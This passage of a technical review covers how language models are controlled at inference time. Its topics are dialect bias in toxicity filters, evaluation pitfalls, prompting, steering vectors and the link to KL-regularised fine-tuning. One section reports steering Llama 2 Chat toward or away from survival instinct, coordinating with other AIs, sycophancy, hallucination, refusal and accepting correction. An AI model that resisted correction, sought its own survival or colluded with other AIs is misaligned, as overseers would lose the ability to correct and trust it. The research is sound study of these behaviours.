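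The same mechanism applies to any attribute. Xu and colleagues expect sentiment control to affect which groups a model writes about, because sentiment data also contains racial bias. They warn that speakers of a minority dialect may have to change how they write to get good results, and that some topics may become unmentionable. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

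### What low toxicity scores mean

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind asked whether people agree with the automatic scores. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in three ways. The first was removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, which at the strictest setting left only 22% of them. The second was an output filter that generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier rated safe. The third was PPLM. The table gives toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per opening.

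| | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

PPLM's reduction in toxicity here was between the large one in the 2020 test and the negligible one in the 2021 test of DExperts. The simple output filter did far better, although it chose among at most four ordinary continuations.

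Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 were false positives, which people did not find toxic. Of the continuations from the model with the strictest training filter that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

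Some divergence of this kind is unavoidable when toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, about 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification lowers the share of toxic texts to 0.1%, only 8% of the flagged texts are. Lowering the score further at that point mostly removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether further improving the automatic scores would reduce toxicity at all.

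Dialect affected the scores as well. When the model trained with the strictest filter continued tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

#### The cost in coverage

The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. But the share of continuations that raters found grammatical, comprehensible and consistent changed by at most 4 percentage points.

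The increase in loss was uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it predicted those about women less well than those about men. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted poorly, than on tweets in White-aligned English.

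These results come from filtering the training data, which produces a different model, so they are only indirect evidence about guided decoding. They still support Xu and colleagues' explanation, because both methods use a biased classifier.

The output filter seemed almost harmless by comparison because it increased loss only slightly, and by similar amounts for every group. However, Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can miss severe bias in a filter. If a filter accepts a text with probability ε, it lowers the text's log-probability by at most log(1/ε), and the loss averages this over the text's n tokens. For example, a filter that accepted only 1% of texts about actresses would raise perplexity on a 100-token text about an actress by less than 5%. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore not evidence that a filter is fair, although a large gap is still evidence of bias.

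### Would better labels help?

Xu and colleagues thought better labels could reduce the problem. Bayes' rule does not itself penalise any dialect, so an accurate classifier would treat harmless text the same way in every dialect. They suggested changing how annotators label comments, or training classifiers in ways that tolerate biased labels, but acknowledged that careful annotation costs more and that existing methods for removing bias were far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues also thought less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

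Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, found that DExperts reduced toxicity more than the other methods they compared but made social bias worse than in plain GPT-2. Their own method, UDDIA, targets both problems by adjusting a small set of the model's parameters during generation. It reduced toxicity and differences between demographic groups, but it needs a list of words describing each group, so it cannot protect groups that are left out.

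Classifiers have kept many of the same biases. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five language models as judges of harmful speech and found that they often flagged reclaimed slurs that gender-queer authors had used without hostility. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many replies that argued against hate, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

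Reward models, which guide many of the newer decoding methods, may have a similar problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of answers where the better one was known. When software translated the prompts and answers into African-American Language, their term for the dialect, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions.

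The models' preference for mainstream English may partly reflect awkward translations. On pairs of texts written by people, only six of the models significantly preferred it, while nine preferred African-American Language. The drop in accuracy matters more directly for guided decoding, but Mire and colleagues had no human-written data to test it with.

### Why results are hard to compare

A biased classifier is harder to detect when the test has the same bias. Many detoxification methods learned from human-labeled comments from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, and researchers then used that API to grade the results. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, describes this as circular evaluation and includes DExperts among its examples. A method that shares the API's bias can score better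 by avoiding harmless text about gay people.

Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scored the toxicity, also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

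This matters because researchers often copy results for older methods from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues took their comparison figures for UDDIA from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published output, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. When they rescored the older methods too, UDDIA did worse against most of them than the published figures had suggested.

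Once Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to rescore old and new output together in this way. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million existing texts as a fixed reference, but these cannot be used to score a new model's output.

#### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Sentiment control has a similar problem, since papers use different prompts and classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran twelve systems on four shared sets of prompts. They used three random seeds and averaged the results of three classifiers.

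The choice of classifier alone changed GeDi's place in the ranking. One classifier classified 97.6% of its texts as having the right sentiment, while another put the figure at 81.0%.

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with those in the original papers, and five of the new results were lower. On sentiment, PPLM rose from 78.8% to 82.2%, while BOLT, which learns a set of adjustments to the logits, fell from 80.1% to 64.9%. The correlation between the original and new results was only 0.31.

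DExperts accounts for much of that disagreement. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, about what a model with no sentiment control would get when half the targets are positive and half negative. Another system, tested on eight combinations of sentiment and topic, scored exactly the 12.5% expected by chance. The control may not have been working at all in these two reruns. Without DExperts, the correlation across the remaining seven pairs rises to about 0.74. The study still gives good reason to distrust small differences between papers, but it is weak evidence that the original results were generally wrong.

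### When users could simply ask

Researchers designed most of these methods for base models, which often fail to follow requests. Instruction tuning made requests much more effective, so a user who wants a cheerful story can ask for one without training a classifier or an expert model. This made prompting a strong and easy alternative to the older methods.

Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared the two approaches in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*. They also made guidance possible for attributes without labelled data. The model to be controlled generated sample texts, a language model labelled them from a description of the attribute, and they trained the classifier on the labelled texts. The classifier therefore also learned from the kind of text it would have to classify.

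For most style tasks, each method continued 50 openings, and three people rated each result from 1 to 10. The table shows how well the text matched the request when the model was Mistral 7B Instruct. NeuroLogic is a guided decoding method that scores each candidate token by generating a likely continuation. The human baseline is Ashok's own writing.

| | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|
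| Model alone | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| FUDGE | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| DExperts | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
| *Air-Decoding* | 6.97 | 6.49 | 6.72 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Human writer | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

Prompting with a plain instruction scored highest on all three tasks and had higher fluency ratings than any of the guided methods. It scored 7.86 on avoiding toxicity, compared with 7.48 for NeuroLogic and 7.35 for FUDGE. On sensational writing, its lead over FUDGE was too small to mean much. The benchmark tested prompting and guidance only as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether guidance would improve a model that already has a good instruction.

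Controlling counts was much harder than controlling style. When the task was to continue a text with exactly five words, prompting succeeded 12% of the time and NeuroLogic 3%. Neither method ever produced exactly two verbs when the task required it. NeuroLogic did better than prompting on some sentence counts. It produced exactly two sentences every time, while prompting did so 92% of the time.

Lorandi and Belz reached the opposite conclusion about prompting. In their tests, the best specialised systems beat two instruction-tuned models, each of which received a request without examples:

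| | Right sentiment | Right topic |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% |

On sentiment, Llama 2 performed about as well as GeDi and much better than PPLM, so the evidence for specialised methods comes mainly from the topic tests. The choice of classifiers may have affected those results. All three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles, in which "World" is one of four sections, and a model prompted only with the word "World" may not write text that they assign to that section. Ashok and Póczos's human raters, by contrast, thought that prompted text fitted the topic "world news" very well. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so they don't show which approach is better in general. Both used models from 2023, which were much worse at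 following instructions than those of 2026.

Fine degrees of an attribute are still hard to request in words. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to replace one sentence in a story or review with another whose sentiment matched a number between −1 and 1. They trained a model of up to 395 million parameters to fill the gap using the text on both sides. It matched the target sentiment more closely than much larger prompted models, and it also beat activation steering and fine-tuned models that write from left to right.

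The comparison with prompting was uneven because the automatic scorer that graded the results had also labelled the small model's training data, while the prompted models had no examples of its scores. In a separate test, eight annotators preferred the small model's sentiment to that of its closest fine-tuned competitor, which had learned from the same scorer. This supports the new architecture but does not show how much of the lead over prompting would remain with an independent evaluator.

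## Steering by adding directions to activations, from 2022

PPLM was slow because it computed a new change to the activations for every token. Steering-vector methods are faster because they compute a direction once and add it to the model's activations whenever it generates text. This works only if a property such as positive sentiment corresponds to roughly the same direction in every context, which was not obvious in advance.

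### One vector per sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much a single added vector can do. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and internal vectors of 768 numbers. For each of a set of sentences x, they looked for a vector z that would make the frozen model write that sentence word for word:

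z* = argmax over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

They started with a random z and used gradient ascent to increase the sentence's log-probability, changing z but not the weights. They then gave the model only z and a start-of-text token, and generated text with greedy decoding.

The sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia and were up to 128 words long. With z added at layer 6 at every step, the model reproduced them perfectly, for a BLEU score of 100. Adding z only at the first step still gave 99.8. Adding z before the first layer reduced the score to 34.0, and adding it after the last layer reduced it to 6.7.

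The low score after the last layer makes sense because a vector added there changes the logits the same way at every step, so it cannot favour different words at different steps.

Finding a vector for one sentence is not yet a practical form of control, since it takes an optimisation run to produce text that someone already has. Arithmetic on the vectors was more useful. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence:

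z_new = z + λ · (mean of positive z − mean of negative z)

At λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Steering in the opposite direction at the same strength turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". High values of λ often caused repetition. Accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained for the task on labelled data, but methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. Most later methods also use a difference between averages, but they take it from activations that the model computes anyway.

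### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis states that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It has roots in older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. For steering, the relevant version says that adding a positive multiple of the direction v to the activations h makes the attribute a more probable:

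p(a | h + αv) > p(a | h), for α > 0

Ideally, unrelated attributes stay as they were.

Much of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations using a weighted sum. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, lists probes that recover geographical locations, dates and the truth of statements. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of feature. In a case Lee and colleagues describe, probes on a small model trained on the board game Othello distinguished black from white pieces only 62% to 75% of the time, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time.

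A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering experiments provide causal evidence, because researchers change the activations and observe the output.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that each claim should name a model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only the last layer, while steering usually works best in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

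A model needs to represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this is compatible with the hypothesis, because the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. However, the directions can't all be exactly perpendicular, only nearly so, which means they interfere with one another. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 10 units of one also adds 1 unit along the other. This is one reason to expect side effects from strong steering.

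### A vector from two prompts

In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, did away with the optimisation. Their method needs only a pair of contrasting prompts and works in four steps:

1. Write two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at layer l, giving h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract to get the steering vector, v = h₊ − h₋, with one vector for each token position.
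4. Run the model on the user's prompt and add c · v to the residual stream entering layer l, at the first positions of the prompt.

The control strength c is typically between 3 and 15. Attention carries the change from the altered positions to later ones, where nothing is added. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

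Turner and colleagues made their main measurements with a vector built from "weddings" minus a blank space, at c = 1. When they added it at layer 6 of 48, more than 90% of 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions on web text about weddings and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. It made a negligible difference to how well the model predicted the missing word in about 30,000 factual statements.

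These side-effect results come from one topic and a steering strength well below the usual range, so they don't show that stronger steering is harmless. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand when large values of c damage the model, and that GPT-2 XL was too weak to test effects on reasoning.

Finding an effective vector also took trial and error. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked less well. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the text angrier, but the same words in lower case had little effect. An hour's search produced no vector that made the model write in French. An attempt to make the model use a special phrase whenever the word "goose" appeared produced only garbled text.

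### Averaging over many examples

The difference between two prompts' activations reflects everything that distinguishes the prompts, including their spelling and length. Averaging these differences over many examples removes much of this noise.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used labelled examples to make models more truthful. The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. For every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up each attention step, they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's activations at the last token. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance.

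They then intervened in only the K most accurate heads. At each generated token, every selected head's output x changes to

x + α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the control strength. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15. The probe's own weights might seem the natural choice for θ, but they worked less well. With each direction at its best strength, the share of LLaMA 7B's answers that were both truthful and informative was 42.3% with the difference of averages and 34.8% with the probe weights. It was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction.

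The table compares this method with alternatives. In the top four rows, each method used 5% of the questions. In the other rows, the methods used half the questions to find the directions and the other half for testing, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the top four.

| | Truthful and informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| With steering | 43.5% | 49.1% |
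| With example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| With both | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| Alpaca (instruction-tuned LLaMA) | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Alpaca with steering | 65.1% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna (instruction-tuned LLaMA) | 51.5% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna with steering | 74.0% | 88.6% |

Prompting with examples beat steering on the base model, and combining the two helped only a little more. The gains were much larger on the instruction-tuned models, but the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative seems to have fallen from about 93% to 84% (the first column divided by the second). As α rises, models more often reply "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. Vicuna's loss on ordinary web text also rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity if the loss uses natural logarithms.

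The directions transferred to other tests without further tuning. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions from Google users. Both tests were multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about the effect on longer answers. Li and colleagues called for tests in realistic conversations.

#### A worked example

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took the difference from pairs of texts that are identical except for one token. Each text is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer, "A" or "B", where one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. If D is the set of questions, the steering vector at layer L is the mean difference in the residual stream at the answer letter:

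v = (1 / |D|) · Σ [h_L(question, wanted answer) − h_L(question, opposite answer)]

Suppose the activations have only three numbers, which represent the answer letter, the behaviour and the topic of the question:

| | Wanted answer | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (wanted answer is A) | (1, 3, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Question 2 (wanted answer is B) | (−1, 4, 5) | (1, 0, 5) | (−2, 4, 0) |
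| Mean difference | | | (0, 3, 0) |

The topic cancels within each pair because both texts contain the same question. The letter cancels in the average because the wanted answer is A for one question and B for the other. With only the first question, the vector would be (2, 2, 0) and would push the model towards the letter A as much as towards the behaviour.

During generation, the model adds a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt. If a token's activations are (0.5, 1, 4), a multiplier of 1 changes them to (0.5, 4, 4) and a multiplier of −1 to (0.5, −2, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the behaviour is spread across many of them.

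#### Results on seven behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 Chat models with seven and 13 billion parameters. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The table shows the average probability that the larger model gave to the answer matching each behaviour on 50 new questions, with steering at layer 13. The last column shows the effect of asking for the behaviour in a system prompt, without steering.

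| | No steering | Vector subtracted | Vector added | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
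| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Adding the vector had a stronger effect than the system prompt on four behaviours and a weaker one on three. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise. Using the prompt and the vector together usually had a larger effect than using either alone. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might have had more effect, so the comparison somewhat favours steering.

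The vectors came from single letters but also affected free text. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers for each behaviour on a ten-point scale. The average rating for accepting correction rose from 2.82 to 4.70, but the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the tests used small ones.

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did not significantly affect general knowledge. In a two-choice version of MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would score 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which produced the lowest figure, reduced the model's margin over guessing from 0.13 to 0.07. Most of the other changes were smaller.

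### Reading a concept and controlling it

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined methods for finding concepts in activations with methods for changing them. To find a direction, they gave the model pairs of inputs that differed in the concept, or instructed it to behave in two opposite ways, such as honestly and dishonestly. They recorded the activations and subtracted within each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most, called the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, and the method can work without labels.

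A direction that detects a concept well may not control it. In a test on how desirable a situation is, a direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, detected the concept most accurately but hardly changed the model's behaviour. The difference between group averages did best across tests of detection, steering and removal. Li and colleagues' result with probe weights fits this pattern.

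Zou and colleagues also compared fixed vectors with more flexible controls on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using Llama 2 Chat:

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of Activation Addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

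The fixed vectors helped much less than the other controls. The method in the fourth row computes a separate vector for each input by taking the difference between the model's activations when instructed to be truthful and when instructed to be untruthful. This takes more than three times as much computation during generation, so the method loses much of its advantage over guided decoding. The trained adapters are small matrices that learn to imitate such changes to the activations. They add almost no computation during generation, but they require training and change the model's effective weights.

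### Adding, projecting out and clamping

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting point. Projection instead removes the component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) · v

Clamping sets the component to a chosen value. The table shows what each operation does to two tokens whose activations along a direction start at 1 and 6:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
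| Original | 1 | 6 |
| Add 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 10 |

Subtraction pushes the first token below zero but leaves half of the second token's component in place. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the same vector regardless of how much of a behaviour is already present. Projection sets both tokens' components to zero, which assumes that zero is the neutral level. If ordinary text averages 5 along the direction, removing the component is itself a strong push. An affine edit solves this by replacing the component with a reference value before adding the desired amount.

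Clamping is most common with sparse autoencoders, which find directions without contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, usually zero. Clamping feature i to the value c adds (c − fᵢ) · dᵢ to the model's activations. This term is c · dᵢ if the feature is absent and zero if the feature already has the value c.

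In the best-known example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its strength made the model more likely to write about the bridge. Lee and colleagues point out that such a feature does not fit definitions based on contrasting pairs, since a bridge has no natural opposite.

The drawback is having to train the autoencoder on a large collection of activations and then work out which feature to use. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse at steering than simple mean differences in a 2025 comparison, although later work improved the results by choosing features more carefully.

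### Conditional and learned steering

A fixed vector cannot express a rule such as "refuse only if the request is harmful", because the model adds it to every request. Conditional steering puts the rule outside the vector. In a simple version, u is a direction that indicates harmful requests and t is a threshold:

h′ = h + αv if h · u > t, and h′ = h otherwise

The model is then steered towards refusal only when its activations resemble those for harmful requests. A harmful request that the detector u misses is not steered. An early input-dependent rule from Zou and colleagues adds v when h · v is positive and subtracts it when h · v is negative, which strengthens whichever tendency is already present. Later methods adjust the steering strength to the context instead of switching the vector on or off.

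Other extensions replace addition with a different operation. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations, which changes their direction but not their length. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, learns a transformation from examples. In general form, it can be written as

h′ = h + B(Ch + d)

where B and C are small learned matrices and d is a learned vector. The change now depends on h, so the same intervention can have different effects in different contexts. However, it needs training data and gradients again, which the simpler methods avoid. Ostermann and colleagues compare its number of trained parameters to that of LoRA.

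### What steering gained and gave up

Compared with guided decoding, steering with a fixed vector needs no second model during generation and adds almost no computation. Li and colleagues' intervention amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, which a developer can store in the model's existing bias terms. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

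Activation Addition takes less computation, but it did not produce better results in a direct comparison. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a later version of the Activation Addition paper, tested a "love" minus "hate" vector on Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters. The comparison included PreADD, a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without an added prefix. The strongest method in the comparison combines the outputs of several models with a classifier.

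| | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity) | Positive reviews turned negative | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 16.0 | 20.7% | 17.2 |
| Activation Addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 39.5% | 29.2 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 36.7% | 17.9 |
| PreADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 42.0% | 19.3 |
| Combined models and classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 47.1% | 17.0 |

The steering vector controlled both attributes about as well as FUDGE, but with much higher perplexity. On prompts from the internet forum /pol/, it reduced toxicity only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0. FUDGE reduced toxicity to 0.269 at a perplexity of 20.5. FUDGE needs a trained classifier, while the vector came from just two words. PreADD also needs no trained classifier, and it did better than the vector on every measure in the table. The paper acknowledges that its method is not the state of the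 art. A vector averaged over many examples might have performed better.

Steering also requires access to the model's internals. DExperts worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, but an outside user cannot add a vector to a model that runs on a company's servers unless the company allows it.

Steering also lacks a defined target. Guided decoding at ω = 1 targets p(x | a), but a multiplier of 3 on a steering vector doesn't correspond to any such distribution. The multiplier specifies how far to move the activations, but not how probable the attribute should become or how much the rest of the text may change. Users have to find a suitable strength by experiment, and the right value can differ between vectors, layers and models.

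## Whether inference-time control differs from changing the policy

A model may write cheerful text because it learned to in training, or because a control pushes it that way at every token. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell which. The weights alone determine the stored policy. The decoder samples from the effective policy, which also includes the effect of any control. In the toy example, the stored policy gives "fine" a probability of 0.090. FUDGE raises this to 0.496 in the effective policy, but it returns to 0.090 as soon as the guidance is off. Fine-tuning could instead raise the stored probability itself to 0.496.

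In principle, inference-time control and changing the policy can produce exactly the same distribution over texts. Even then, the model may arrive at its answers differently.

### One target for fine-tuning and guided decoding

Developers often fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning, using a reward r(x) such as a reward model's score for a finished text x. If the reward were all that counted, the best policy would write the highest-scoring text every time. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model p:

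J(q) = (average of r(x) under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the new policy and β sets the price of each unit of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that this objective has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and substituting p* gives, in a few lines of algebra that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full,

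J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every q. The second is zero if q equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the only optimum.

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the attribute probability, r(x) = log p(a | x). Then exp(r(x) / β) is p(a | x) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, p* is p(x | a), the same target that guided decoding takes from Bayes' rule, and other values of β correspond to a control strength of ω = 1/β on the whole text. The table compares three policies for the toy example at β = 1, with attribute probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9:

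| | terrible | slow | fine | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | −2.40 |
| Always "fine" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.51 |
| p* | 0.204 | 0.300 | 0.496 | −1.81 |

Always writing "fine" earns the highest reward, but the penalty of 2.41 makes it worse than leaving the model unchanged. The optimum is the distribution that FUDGE produced by reweighting.

A decoder needs this target one token at a time. The probability that p* gives to the beginning of a text is the sum over all texts that start that way. This equals p(beginning) times the average of exp(r / β) over the original model's continuations, divided by Z. Dividing the value for the longer beginning by the value for the shorter one gives

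p*(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · E[exp(r / β) | x₁ … xₜ] / E[exp(r / β) | x₁ … xₜ₋₁]

where E stands for that average. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this factorisation. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) uses it in logarithmic form, training a separate module to supply the term that the decoder adds to a frozen model's log-probabilities.

Ideal guided decoding and ideal fine-tuning on this objective therefore produce any given text with the same probability. Korbak and colleagues compare them to two families of algorithms in statistics. Fine-tuning searches for weights whose policy comes as close as possible to p*, while decoding methods are designed to sample from p* without storing it in weights.

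#### Where each route falls short

In practice, neither route reaches p*. A guided decoder replaces the true average with a learned prediction, and Hu and colleagues score only the model's top candidates to save time. The usual way to apply the control strength, raising the predicted attribute probability to the power ω, adds another error. It is exact only at ω = 1, because the true formula averages p(a | x)^ω over the possible endings. Suppose an opening leads half the time to a text with attribute probability 0.9 and half the time to one with 0.01. At ω = 2, the usual shortcut gives the opening a factor of 0.455², or 0.207, while the exact factor is 0.405. Mudgal and colleagues, whose rule averages the reward itself, acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts.

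With fine-tuning, there may instead be no setting of the weights that produces p*, and training may stop well short of the best one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many algorithms in use optimise approximations of the objective.

The theory therefore doesn't predict which approach will do better. Mudgal and colleagues compared them by plotting reward against KL divergence from the original model. They looked only at divergences below 10, because policies that diverge further tend to overfit the reward. For best-of-K, the divergence is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, or 2.93 when choosing the best of 50 answers.

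A fault in the reward affects both inference-time control and training. If a classifier wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, the target distribution p* gives that dialect too little probability, and a more accurate sampler or a longer training run will only reproduce the bias more closely.

The equivalence also covers only this kind of fine-tuning. Ordinary training on example texts trains the model to match the distribution of the examples. The 2021 test in which DExperts beat further training on non-toxic web text therefore compared two methods with different targets.

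We also can't learn much about how a method works from a match in outputs. Any effective policy q that covers the same texts as p is the optimum for some reward, namely r(x) = β · log(q(x) / p(x)). Even a steering vector therefore has a matching reward, although nobody chose that reward. Following the added vector through the network is a more useful way to compare steering with the other methods.

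### A vector at the output is a fixed logit bias

The simplest case is a vector αv added after the last layer. If we ignore normalisation, this shifts the logits by α · (U · v) in every context, where U is the unembedding matrix. Steering after the last layer is therefore weighted decoding with a fixed score for each token, like vocabulary shifting.

Suppose U · v is −1 for "terrible", 0 for "slow" and 1 for "fine". Steering at strength 2 then reverses the toy distribution in this context, just as the expert and anti-expert pair did at α = 1.

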